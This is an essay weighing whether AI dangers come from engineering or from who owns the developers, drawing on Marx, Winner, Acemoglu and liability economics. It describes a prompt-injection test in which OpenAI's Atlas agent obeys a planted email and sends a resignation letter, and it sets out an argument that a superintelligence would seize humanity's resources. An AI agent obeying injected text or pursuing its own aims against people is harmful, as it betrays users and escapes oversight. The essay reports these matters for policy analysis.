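# Whether AI risks depend on who owns the developer or come from the engineering alone

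## What the question asks and what would answer it

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where those dangers come from. Some see security flaws, capabilities that help attackers as much as defenders, and breakdowns in systems that people rely on as engineering problems that would arise whoever owned the companies building AI. Others think the companies' owners and their incentives decide which risks the companies take and how carefully they manage them. The answer matters for policy because research money and technical standards address engineering problems, while liability law, public shareholdings and non-profit control act on ownership and incentives.

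A web browser shows why it is hard to tell whether a risk depends on who owns the developer or comes from the engineering alone. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that uses a language model to read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Anyone who can place text in material the agent reads can try to give it instructions. When an AI system follows an outsider's instructions in this way, security researchers call it prompt injection.

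OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company trained a second model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model writes a hostile message, tries it on a simulation of the agent, reads a record of the agent's reasoning, and revises the message. It put one such message in a user's inbox, ordering the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the message, treated it as a genuine instruction, and sent the resignation letter.

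Prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* explains that a language model receives a user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. The flaw is not limited to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, a rival browser maker that had earlier disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, had warned that all AI-powered browsers are open to such attacks. OpenAI retrained its agent against the new attacks but still described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

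But OpenAI also chose to release the agent mode, even though by its own account it had been building defences against this kind of attack since long before the launch. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, described the feature as experimental. Users soon found vulnerabilities. Fortune (2025) reported in October that one of them had shown how a hidden action behind a button on a web page could make the agent overwrite a user's clipboard with a malicious link, ready for the user to paste.

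An engineer can argue that no owner could have shipped a browser agent without this flaw, because nobody knows how to build one, and a critic of the company can reply that any owner could have waited or shipped an agent with no access to logged-in accounts. Both claims are true, so the case cannot settle the argument.

### The two theses, strong and weak

A hazard, as distinct from a risk, is something a technology can do that causes harm, whether or not it ever happens. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm, given the hazard, how widely people use the system, and how well its makers safeguard it. For example, prompt injection is a hazard, and the risk from Atlas also depends on how many people give the agent access to their email.

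The engineering thesis is the claim that the main AI risks come from the technology and would arise under any owner. Its strong form predicts that changing the owner without changing the technology would leave the risk the same size. In its weak form, the claim is only that the hazards and most of the work of reducing them are technical, and owners can still make a risk somewhat larger or smaller.

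According to the ownership thesis, developers' ownership and incentives determine which AI risks arise and how developers manage them. The strong form implies that most of the dangers would shrink or vanish under an owner with different incentives. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang came close to this view in 2021 when he said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." In the weak form, the hazards exist regardless of incentives, but incentives meaningfully change how much harm people suffer.

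A person can hold both weak forms at once, and Schneier and Sanders come close to doing so. After quoting Chiang, their *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* sorts AI's problems by cause. It attributes some to technology, such as that AI systems lack context, mix up facts and can be fooled by stupid tricks. It attributes others to incentives, such as who bears the energy costs and whether publishers lose content and revenue. Its example is an AI assistant for a doctor. The same software could free the doctor to spend longer with each patient, or let the practice's managers give that doctor five times the patients and dismiss the other four doctors.

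The dispute between the weak forms is therefore about how much of a given risk would change if the owner changed, and at what point in the making of the product.

Two heads of leading laboratories have spoken as if ownership accounts for some of the risk. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety and alignment concerns made it the wrong time to sell shares to the public (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Two months later Dario Amodei took his company, Anthropic, public and promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). That promise makes sense only if new shareholders might press the company to compromise on safety. Neither remark is strong evidence, though, because a chief executive who postpones a share sale has good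 reason to cite safety whatever the real cause, and a pledge on the day of a listing is easy to make before anyone has tested it.

### Five places where an owner could matter

A risk develops in five steps: a developer chooses what to build, the product turns out to have certain hazards, people use it more or less widely, the developer spends more or less on safeguards, and somebody pays for the harm. An owner may have more influence at some steps than at others.

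Ownership could most obviously affect risk through the choice of product. OpenAI had no scientific need to build an agent that acts inside a browser where the user is logged in to a bank. Schneier and Sanders make a similar argument about scale, that the technology doesn't require developers to retrain models constantly at the largest possible size or run them on every web search.

Once the product exists, an owner has much less say over its hazards. If a state laboratory built a browser agent from today's language models, the agent would also be vulnerable to prompt injection. Some hazards look more like developers' choices. Schneier and Sanders observe that the large developers have worked on keeping models within their guardrails, yet the models still flatter users far more than a human would and answer confidently when they lack the knowledge to do so. They blame this on developers who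 prefer to please customers. They may be right, but a model that learns from people's approval will tend to learn flattery whoever collects the ratings, so this example alone can't show whether the cause is the developers' preference or the training method.

How widely people use a system can outweigh everything an engineer does to it. The expected number of successful attacks on a browser agent is roughly

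tasks performed × share of tasks that meet hostile text × chance that the attack works.

In a hypothetical case, agents perform ten million tasks, one task in 10,000 exposes the agent to hostile text, and one attack in a hundred works, so ten attacks succeed. If engineers then halve the success rate while the sales department quadruples use, twenty attacks succeed, even though the product is better defended. Whoever controls the company decides whether to expand. OpenAI itself acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

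Safeguards require money or computing power, or make the product less convenient, so here too somebody has to choose. For Atlas, OpenAI paid for the automated attacker and for retraining. It also offered a mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, a mode that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites, and requests for confirmation before a purchase or an email. If the ownership thesis is right, an owner in a hurry for growth will invest less in these safeguards than one who is not. According to the engineering thesis, the binding limit is knowledge, since no amount of spending can yet guarantee security.

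It also matters who pays when an agent causes harm. OpenAI advises users to limit the agent's access to logged-in sites, review confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. This advice is sensible, but it leaves part of the precaution to the user. If an agent forwards someone's tax documents to a thief, that person bears the loss unless the law assigns it to someone else. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision an externality. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive shifts some of this cost back to the developer. As Kalash (2026) points out in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies no-fault liability, which means an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability is not a term in the multiplication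 above, but it gives the developer a reason to care about every term, and a law can change it without changing who owns the developer.

### Ownership is not control, competition or regulation

Owning an organisation means having the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave open about it, and a claim on what it earns. Arguments about "who owns AI" tend to treat three other things as part of ownership.

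Control is the power to decide what an organisation does, and a person can have it without owning shares. Sam Altman runs OpenAI but turned down a stake in it, a decision he now regrets, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. If he takes a risk with a product, a shareholding in OpenAI is not his motive.

A developer's ownership can change while its competition stays the same. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after selling about 980 million shares. The company gained many new owners but still had the same rivals. One of those rivals, Google, holds more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. The distinction between ownership and competition matters because competition can turn into a race, in which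 being first is valuable enough that each competitor gains by cutting safety. Two government laboratories in rival countries could race as hard as two companies.

Regulators can also shape a company without owning any of it. In 2025 OpenAI said it had decided, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to keep its non-profit parent in control of the business. Kalash argues that a state that regulates an AI company and also holds shares in it may become less willing to investigate it or impose liability on it, so public ownership could weaken regulation even as it changes the owner's motives.

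### Who owns the developers in late 2026

Several of the main developers do not fit a simple ownership label. OpenAI's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake after the October 2025 reorganisation at 26%, while Microsoft (2025) put its own at roughly 27%, so the Foundation had control without being the largest shareholder. Both percentages predate OpenAI's fundraising in 2026. The company remains unlisted, though The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list in 2027.

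DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, is still rightly described as a private Chinese firm, but state investors took on a larger role in it during 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of the company before it first took outside money in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most of the new investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and has voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). State-owned investors supplied 2% of the first round and about 27% of the second, in October, according to figures from The Information cited in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

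SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, went public in June 2026, five months before Anthropic (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Elon Musk holds 46.4% of SpaceX and the next-largest holder has 3.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*.

| Developer | Kind of organisation | Main owners | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
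| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled | Public shareholders, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Listed, founder-controlled | Elon Musk (about 46%), public shareholders | Musk |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | Microsoft, OpenAI Foundation, staff, other investors | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
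| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | Founders and staff, Amazon, Google, public shareholders | Co-founders (50.1% of votes); a trust elects four of seven directors |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese firm | Liang, technology companies, state investors | Liang |
| Apertus | Public project | Swiss public institutions | The same institutions |

Apertus, in the last row, is a language model from Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres. Every other row is a business.

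### The test, and why the leading developers mostly fail it

A researcher could decide between the theses by comparing the same technology under different owners. Ideally, the researcher would give identical copies of Atlas to a listed company, a foundation and a government ministry, let each decide when and how to release it, and measure the resulting harm. Nobody will run that experiment. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which a change such as a sale or a law alters one factor for some organisations and not others, so that a researcher can estimate that factor's effect.

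Ordinary comparisons can be misleading because of confounders, which are factors that differ along with ownership and may be the real cause of a difference in safety. Schneier and Sanders contrast American laboratories with Chinese developers, who work in a different political and economic system and give away smaller and cheaper models. That system may explain the difference, but so may US restrictions on China's access to the most advanced chips, because a company short of chips has good reason to build small models whoever owns it. Founders' beliefs can also be a confounder. People who worry about AI may choose an unusual legal structure because they worry, and if their company then behaves cautiously, the structure may have had little effect.

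Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of holding too much constant. Suppose a researcher compares a public and a private developer only where both spend the same on safeguards and release at the same speed, and finds the same rate of harm. That would be little evidence against the ownership thesis, because spending and speed are how an owner is supposed to affect risk. A better comparison would match the technology and, as far as possible, the regulator and the number of rivals, but let the owners' decisions differ.

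The leading developers are a poor sample by this standard, because nearly all are private-sector companies competing for the same customers. Brave warns that every AI-powered browser shares the prompt-injection flaw. This is consistent with the engineering thesis, but it is also what the ownership thesis predicts if commercial firms in a hurry make all the browsers. When ownership hardly varies across the sample, a result that is the same everywhere cannot count against ownership as the cause. Apertus does have a different kind of owner, but it also differs from the commercial models in its training data and computing, and one case is a weak basis for any conclusion.

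Comparing Anthropic before and after its listing would be a misleading natural experiment, even though the company took in new owners on a known date. The sale brought in a great deal of cash, which could pay for more safety work or for faster development, and the company's models will keep changing. Most importantly, the shares on sale came to only about 7% of the company, by The Tech Portal's figures, and the co-founders kept a majority of the votes, so ownership changed a little and control hardly changed. If Anthropic behaves the same in 2027 as it did in 2026, that could mean that owners do not matter, or that the new owners never had the power to change anything.

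Older industries come closer to passing the test, because in some of them public and private owners run the same kind of equipment under the same regulator. Using them as evidence also requires judging how far a finding about, say, power stations applies to language models.

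## Arguments that the technology, or its owner, is the source of the danger

The dispute is much older than AI. In nineteenth-century Britain, steam-driven mills maimed and exhausted many of their workers, and critics had to decide whether to blame the machines or the mill-owners. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who agreed about most things, gave answers that are hard to reconcile.

### Marx and Engels on the factory

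Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that machinery "considered alone" shortens the working day, lightens the work and makes producers richer. In the mills of his time, where owners used it for profit, it lengthened the day, intensified the work and turned many producers into paupers. Since the machinery was the same in both cases, Marx attributed the harm to capitalists' use of it.

According to Marx, the economists of his day accepted this distinction but concluded that harms not caused by machinery as such were only apparent, and that anyone who complained about them must be an enemy of machinery. Marx answered with a courtroom speech for Bill Sykes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, who blames the knife for the cut throat and asks the jury whether they would really abolish something so useful to surgeons and diners. The choice between keeping knives and abolishing them is a false one because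 it ignores the man who held the knife.

The first half of Marx's comparison is the weak point in his argument, since nobody has ever observed a machine "considered alone". Someone always sets its speed and the pay of the worker beside it. His own footnotes show how much these decisions matter. Factory inspectors reported in 1866 that legal protection against dangerous machinery had done some good, but that owners were now running the machines faster. Most mills forbade workers to clean moving machines but let them do it anyway, because stopping the machines reduced output. The inspectors counted 906 accidents from cleaning moving machines in six months. Workers usually did the thorough cleaning, unpaid, on Saturdays, when accidents were 25% above the average for the previous five days even though the shift was three hours shorter.

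The machines and their owners were the same on Saturday as on Thursday, but on Saturday workers had more cleaning to do and hurried to finish it because it was unpaid. A spinning frame can crush a finger whoever owns it, but the number of crushed fingers depended on the speed and the pay rules. A mill owned by its workers could have had the same Saturday accidents if it paid by the piece.

The law also changed the risk without changing the owners. The Factory Act of 1864 made the potteries clean more than 200 workshops, some for the first time. Marx thought such laws would soon reach a limit under private ownership. Doctors wanted 500 cubic feet of air for each worker, and he argued that requiring this by law would ruin thousands of small employers.

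But some employers wanted a legal limit on working hours. J. Simpson, a London box-maker, told a government commission that he would sign any petition for it, because after closing for the night he worried that others were working later and "getting away his orders". Simpson owned the business, but competition made it expensive for him to shorten hours on his own.

In *On Authority* (1872), Engels argued against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He asked them to suppose that the revolution was over and the workers owned the cotton mill. Cotton would still have to pass through at least six operations, so everyone would have to start and stop at agreed hours. Trains would still need exact timing to avoid accidents, and a ship in danger would still need a crew that obeyed at once. Engels concluded that large-scale machinery subjects people to "a veritable despotism independent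 of all social organisation". The engineering thesis has the same form, but it is about danger rather than authority.

Engels shows that steam power requires workers to keep common hours, but not that those hours must be long. In 1845 the factory inspector Leonard Horner reasoned that a sensible mill-owner would already be running his machines at the fastest safe speed, so a working day of less than twelve hours must reduce output. Parliament then cut the day to ten hours, and Marx reports that Horner later cited his own forecast as proof of how badly he had underestimated what machines and workers could do. The supposed technical limit rose after the law shortened the day, though partly because mills ran their machines at higher speeds, which the inspectors later blamed for accidents.

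Engels also allowed that an elected delegate or a majority vote could settle day-to-day questions, and he mocked anarchists who thought this made a real difference. It might make a difference to safety, because people are likely to vote differently on a machine's speed when they could be injured by it.

### What a technology requires and what it merely suits

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger claim is that a technology requires a certain social arrangement because it could not work in practice without it. The weaker claim is that the technology is strongly compatible with an arrangement but could work with another. His clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any regime. Solar power, according to its advocates, suits local democracy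 but does not require it.

Winner also separates conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. A ship at sea may need a captain, but that does not mean the country needs one. When the ship is docked, it needs only a caretaker.

Training a leading AI model takes so much money and computing power that it requires a large organisation. That organisation need not be a company, since a state or a consortium could also pay for the training. Advanced AI is therefore compatible with private ownership but does not require it.

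In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Butterick goes further and calls AI "inherently political technology". He thinks it will corrode liberal democracy even if it works as intended, because it only has to amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital. But an argument that depends on existing trends can show compatibility at most, because AI would have less concentration to amplify in a society where many people already owned the capital.

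Another of Winner's examples suggests that public ownership alone is not enough to prevent harm. Researchers at the University of California, a public institution, developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The developers had built the harvester for the existing market, and market forces then concentrated the industry, though two scholars who studied the episode concluded that the developers had not intended this.

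Winner concludes that who chooses the design matters a great deal when a technology is flexible. If its dangerous properties are fixed, however, no choice of design or social system helps, and what matters is whether to build it at all.

### Superintelligence under any owner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, place superintelligence in the second group. They mean an AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, and the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the conclusion. The argument runs roughly like this:

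1. Developers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals and cannot read them off afterwards.
2. A system made this way ends up with aims that only loosely match what its developers trained it for. Evolution, similarly, shaped people to seek out calories, and people went on to invent sweeteners that have none.
3. A system far more capable than people, with aims of its own, would have reason to take the resources people live on and would be able to do it.
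4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

None of the premises is about who owns the developer. A charity, a ministry and a listed company would all use the same training methods and get the same result. If the first three premises are true, the strong engineering thesis is true for this danger, whether or not it is true for browser agents.

A defender of the ownership thesis can accept every premise and still object that the danger arises only if somebody decides to build superintelligence before the methods improve. Owners have a great deal of influence over whether and when to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that one builder is enough to cause the disaster, which is why they want an international halt rather than better companies.

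If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of building a superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If new owners halve the chance at every developer, the figure falls to 65%. If only five of the ten get new owners, it is still 81%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any danger that a single developer can cause. Reforming only some owners reduces the overall risk slightly, and even reforming all of them reduces it by a smaller proportion than the risk at each developer.

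### Chiang and Acemoglu on who controls AI

Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism is harder to assess than it looks, because it describes what people fear, which may not be what can hurt them. Someone who dreads losing a job to AI is usually afraid of what an employer will do, and the employer is a better target for that fear than the software. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one exception is the fear that AI will kill everyone.

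Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, addresses that exception in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), a syndicated column published in the Oman Observer. He argues that any technology can be used for good or bad, so what ultimately matters is who controls it, what they want and which rules bind them. He points out that no amount of car safety research would have stopped a man from driving into a crowd in Charlottesville in 2017.

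He then asks the reader to imagine the world one year before superintelligence arrives, or before AI starts to act for itself if that comes sooner. AI is already extremely capable but does not yet act for itself, so some group of people, which Acemoglu calls Corporation X, controls it. Corporation X could destroy democracy if it wanted to, and guardrails in the model would not stop it because the company can use its own technology however it likes. It might also do so unintentionally, by enriching its shareholders until inequality undermines democratic government. In his view, a rival Corporation Y would not help, since competition could make both more ruthless. The threat that people attribute to superintelligence would therefore arrive before superintelligence does.

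Acemoglu's argument depends heavily on how he defines the date. If he counts only harms before the day AI first acts for itself, humans cause all of them by definition, and the argument has no bearing on what happens afterward. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a related complaint about one of his earlier articles, comparing its reasoning to saying that there is no need to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already worsening hurricanes and wildfires. The 2024 column is more careful because it gives a reason for thinking the human danger comes first, but this does not show that the human danger is the only one or the larger one.

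Control is also less complete than the story of Corporation X implies, and who has it depends partly on engineering. In OpenAI's test of the Atlas browser, the company controlled the model and the user controlled the account, but the agent followed instructions in an outsider's message.

Even if Acemoglu's argument works, it is about control, objectives and regulation rather than ownership. His remedies are stronger institutions to rein in technology companies and stronger democratic pressure on governments that control AI, so he plainly expects that a government in Corporation X's place would need watching too.

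In 2024 Acemoglu thought it highly unlikely that the field was on the path to superintelligence. He has since become more impressed by what AI can do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, quotes him as saying that anyone who still thinks AI is a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings plausible words together, must have their "head in the sand". His case for control evidently never depended on AI being weak, because he still wants society to redirect it through tools that make workers more effective, limits on the dominance of big technology companies and a stronger voice for workers.

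### Lovely and the Soviet objection

The journalist Garrison Lovely blames companies more directly. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* (2024) summarizes his article for the American socialist magazine. He argues that an obedient artificial general intelligence would be the worker capitalists dream of, because it would need no wages or bathroom breaks and would never join a union. In his view, that prospect explains why the vast majority of the money in AI goes into making systems more capable, autonomous and profitable.

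Lovely also doubts that anyone would switch off a dangerous system, because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. He thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. He concludes that the real divide is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

When Lovely posted this summary on an online forum, a reader objected to the article's line "it's capitalism versus humanity." The reader agreed that the drive to advance AI quickly makes safety harder and that capitalist competition is one source of that drive, but denied that capitalism is special. The Soviet Union, which was not capitalist, built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. It also seemed no better at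 handling dangerous technology safely, as Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk showed. The reader added that in China the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs part of the investment, for reasons of security, control, growth and strategic rivalry that would remain if private ownership ended.

A second reader defended part of Lovely's case from the opposite political side, arguing that AI progress depends mainly on accumulating computing hardware and that capitalism rewards people for accumulating capital. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of national output on computers, but the officials who made that decision would gain little personally, whereas private owners expect to get rich. This reader mostly counted the argument in capitalism's favour, but noted that anyone who thinks fast progress is bad could see it as a reason to restrain capitalism. The first reader accepted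 that AI probably advances faster under capitalism, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system a useful way of thinking about extinction risk.

In his reply, Lovely conceded that he had tried to describe the world as it is, without claiming much about a different system. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build general AI. But Lovely found it interesting that the leading laboratories were all corporations, and he suggested why. A firm maximises profit, and replacing labour can raise it dramatically. A government has to balance growth and military advantage against stability, popular support and its reputation abroad, and general AI might help some of these and damage others. He argued that if the risk of catastrophe is an externality, a government is more likely to pay to reduce it,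 while a firm is more likely to pass it on to everyone else.

The Soviet example is good evidence against the idea that state ownership is safe, but weaker evidence against Lovely's fallback position that firms tend to pass on more of the harm to others than governments do. The Soviet Union was racing the United States, so its weapons programmes reflect the effects of that rivalry as much as those of state ownership. Soviet leaders also did not have to win elections, so the "popular support" on Lovely's list applied to them much less.

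His reply also has a gap. A government that cares about all its citizens is probably still better than a company that counts only its shareholders' losses, but it has less reason to care about people in other countries. If a country has a twentieth of the world's people and a disaster would strike all countries equally, its government can ignore nineteen-twentieths of the harm.

Two other comments in the thread focused on optimisation rather than ownership. One reader wanted the line to read "optimisation versus humanity", which blames the single-minded pursuit of any target, including profit. Another challenged Lovely's claim that superhuman agents ruthlessly optimise for a reward. This reader wrote that language models seemed to accept correction more or less by default, and that people have little reason to build a ruthless agent that would predictably harm them. This is also an objection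 to Yudkowsky and Soares's second and third premises, but it relies on how models behaved when the comment was written. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, offers what its publisher calls a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. Such a plan would change who controls AI, but the same shareholders could still own the companies that develop it.

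### Whether the two causes can be separated

Schneier and Sanders think much of this argument comes from mixing two kinds of problem. They write that society's choices about the technology and about the economic system "need not be coupled". They conclude that popular proposals, such as pausing AI research, halting data centre construction or having the federal government screen advanced models, target the technology and miss the social causes. They instead propose making companies pay for energy and environmental damage, taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law and giving corporations duties to people other than their majority shareholders.

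Their examples do not stay where they put them.

| Problem | Their label | What the other cause contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Falling for stupid tricks | Technology | Models improved because large developers made it a priority |
| Flattery and unfounded confidence | Technology | Developers choose to train models that please users |
| Who pays for the energy | Capitalism | The size of the bill depends on hard problems of efficiency |
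| A doctor with five times the patients | Capitalism | The software must be good enough to replace four doctors |

Most of the entries in the last column come from the essay itself. The essay acknowledges that capitalism and technology steer each other but does not change its labels to reflect this. The doctor's caseload is a further difficulty, because a public health service with no shareholders might also give one doctor five times the patients if it had a long waiting list and a fixed budget.

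The distinction is still useful if we ask about every problem whether anyone knows how to fix it and whether anyone who could fix it has a reason to. No one knows how to fix prompt injection, but unfair energy bills have a known fix, and whether it is applied depends on whether those who could apply it have a reason to.

Schneier and Sanders are right that a pause would do nothing about unfair energy bills. But whether to reject a pause also depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. If they are, a halt is the only remedy that works, and taxing the developers' profits would not prevent the danger.

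The critic Evgeny Morozov argues that ownership and engineering cannot be separated as causes. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he criticises a tendency he finds throughout socialist thought to treat technology as neutral equipment that a better owner will use better. Developers trained large language models on cheaply scraped text, tuned them to sound plausible and charged for access by usage. He argues that these choices reflect venture capitalists' timetables, advertising markets and legal manoeuvres over intellectual property. Developers also chose the chat window to encourage attachment, since it makes a model feel like a companion rather than a library. A new owner of such a system would inherit those decisions.

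Morozov's argument has a precedent in the historian David Noble's work on factory automation. Noble found that when engineers had several ways to automate a machine, owners systematically chose the ones that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when these were less efficient. Morozov also raises a problem he thinks democratic oversight cannot solve. People would have to judge AI by their values, but using AI is already changing what they think about authorship, teaching and intimacy, so they have no fixed values by which to govern it.

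The argument proves less about the technology itself than it seems to. Morozov counts closed models in distant data centres among the results of capitalist choices, yet Chinese technology companies give away models that people can run on their own computers. Prompt injection also has nothing to do with advertising. Morozov accepts that language models could have developed differently, and he wants cities, cooperatives and artists to try some of the alternatives. If those alternatives exist, the owner's influence on the design is strong but not permanent.

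Morozov's view therefore supports the ownership thesis, but implies that a change of owner takes time to have an effect. Winner had made a similar point about technology in general: people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a system, and they lose it as money, equipment and habit build up around the early choices. On this account, a government that nationalised OpenAI would get models and products designed for somebody else's purposes, and should expect little to change until it had trained and designed its own.

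## What economic models predict about owners and safety

Lovely suggests that firms are more likely than governments to pass the risk of a catastrophe on to everyone else. Whether they are depends on what each stands to lose. Economists make such claims precise by building models that specify who decides, what each choice costs and who bears the harm, and then working out what a self-interested decision-maker would do. A model can show which features of an owner would matter, and whether being private or public is one of them, but it can't show how a particular laboratory behaves.

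### The firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, but nobody can pay more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies how this limit changes behaviour. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot fully pay what a court says it owes. Companies reach that point sooner because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested.

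In Shavell's model, a party chooses an amount of care, x. More care lowers p(x), the chance of an accident that would do harm L. Society does best when

x + p(x) × L

is as small as possible. Suppose the party has assets y, which are worth less than L, and the law makes it pay for any accident it causes. If it cares only about average outcomes, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) × y.

A party with very few assets takes no care at all, and beyond that point care rises with assets.

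If a $300 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it saves society an expected $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $10 billion to lose would save an expected $100 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. It would need at least $30 billion to lose before the safeguard paid for itself.

A firm worth $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading, could pay the whole $100 billion, so it gains the full $1 billion from the safeguard and buys it. Both firms are private and want profit, and they choose differently only because one has more to lose. If the disaster would instead do $100 trillion of harm, the same cut in its probability would be worth $1 trillion to society but at most $20 billion to the larger firm, because the firm can lose no more than the $2 trillion it is worth. A company's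 market value might also collapse after a disaster, leaving victims with much less than the share price had suggested.

A state could pay $100 billion too, but taxpayers would fund both that payment and the safeguard. Officials would pay for neither themselves, so the firm's calculation doesn't settle their decision. They are more likely to think about whether they would lose their jobs after a disaster, and whether voters would give them any credit for preventing one.

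Suppose instead that the officials are conscientious and count all their own citizens' potential losses. If 40% of the harm would fall abroad, the safeguard saves citizens $600 million and the officials buy it. If 80% would fall abroad, it saves citizens only $200 million, and the officials decline, as the small firm did. Lawsuits by foreign victims could change this calculation, but only if a court could make the state pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who avoid having to pay. A small company belongs in the first group, and a state that refuses to recognise a foreign court in the second.

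A non-profit with $10 billion makes the same calculation as the small firm if it cares only about its own survival. If it also cares about the people it might harm, it has a second reason to buy the safeguard, because its assets would cover only $10 billion of the damage from a disaster and leave victims with $90 billion in uncompensated losses. If it values each dollar of those losses at 25 cents, the safeguard is worth another $225 million to it, for a total of $325 million, and it buys the safeguard. The legal form matters here only if it makes the developer care about victims in this way.

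The limit on assets also affects whether a developer releases a product at all. Suppose a product would earn $500 million and its total benefit to society is also $500 million. The $10 billion firm expects to pay 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, so it releases the product without the safeguard. The expected harm is $2 billion, and even with the safeguard the cost to society would be $1.3 billion, so no firm should release the product. The $2 trillion firm would not release it.

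Shavell found that limited assets do less to weaken the incentive to take care under a negligence rule, because a party that took proper care owes nothing. If the court treats the safeguard as proper care, buying it saves the firm 2% of its assets rather than 1%, and the break-even point falls from $30 billion to $15 billion. A later paper, also called *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the ranking of legal rules reverses when care takes money rather than effort, so that ranking is less certain than the basic point about assets.

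Compulsory insurance would make the firm account for the missing $90 billion. An insurer covering the full harm would charge about $2 billion without the safeguard and $1 billion with it, so the firm would spend $300 million to save $1 billion. But if the insurer cannot check for the safeguard, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can also shut out parties with few assets, including some who ought to take part. In AI, these could include small non-profits and university laboratories.

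A regulator could order every developer to install the safeguard, but Shavell argues that a firm that obeys such rules will still release too many risky products, because it doesn't pay for the remaining harm.

### What a contract leaves open

Shavell's model applies to any injurer, but Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built one in which ownership matters. It examines when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a company to do so. If a contract could specify everything, the choice would not matter, because the government could demand the same service from a company as from its own employees. Real contracts leave some decisions unspecified, and the owner makes them.

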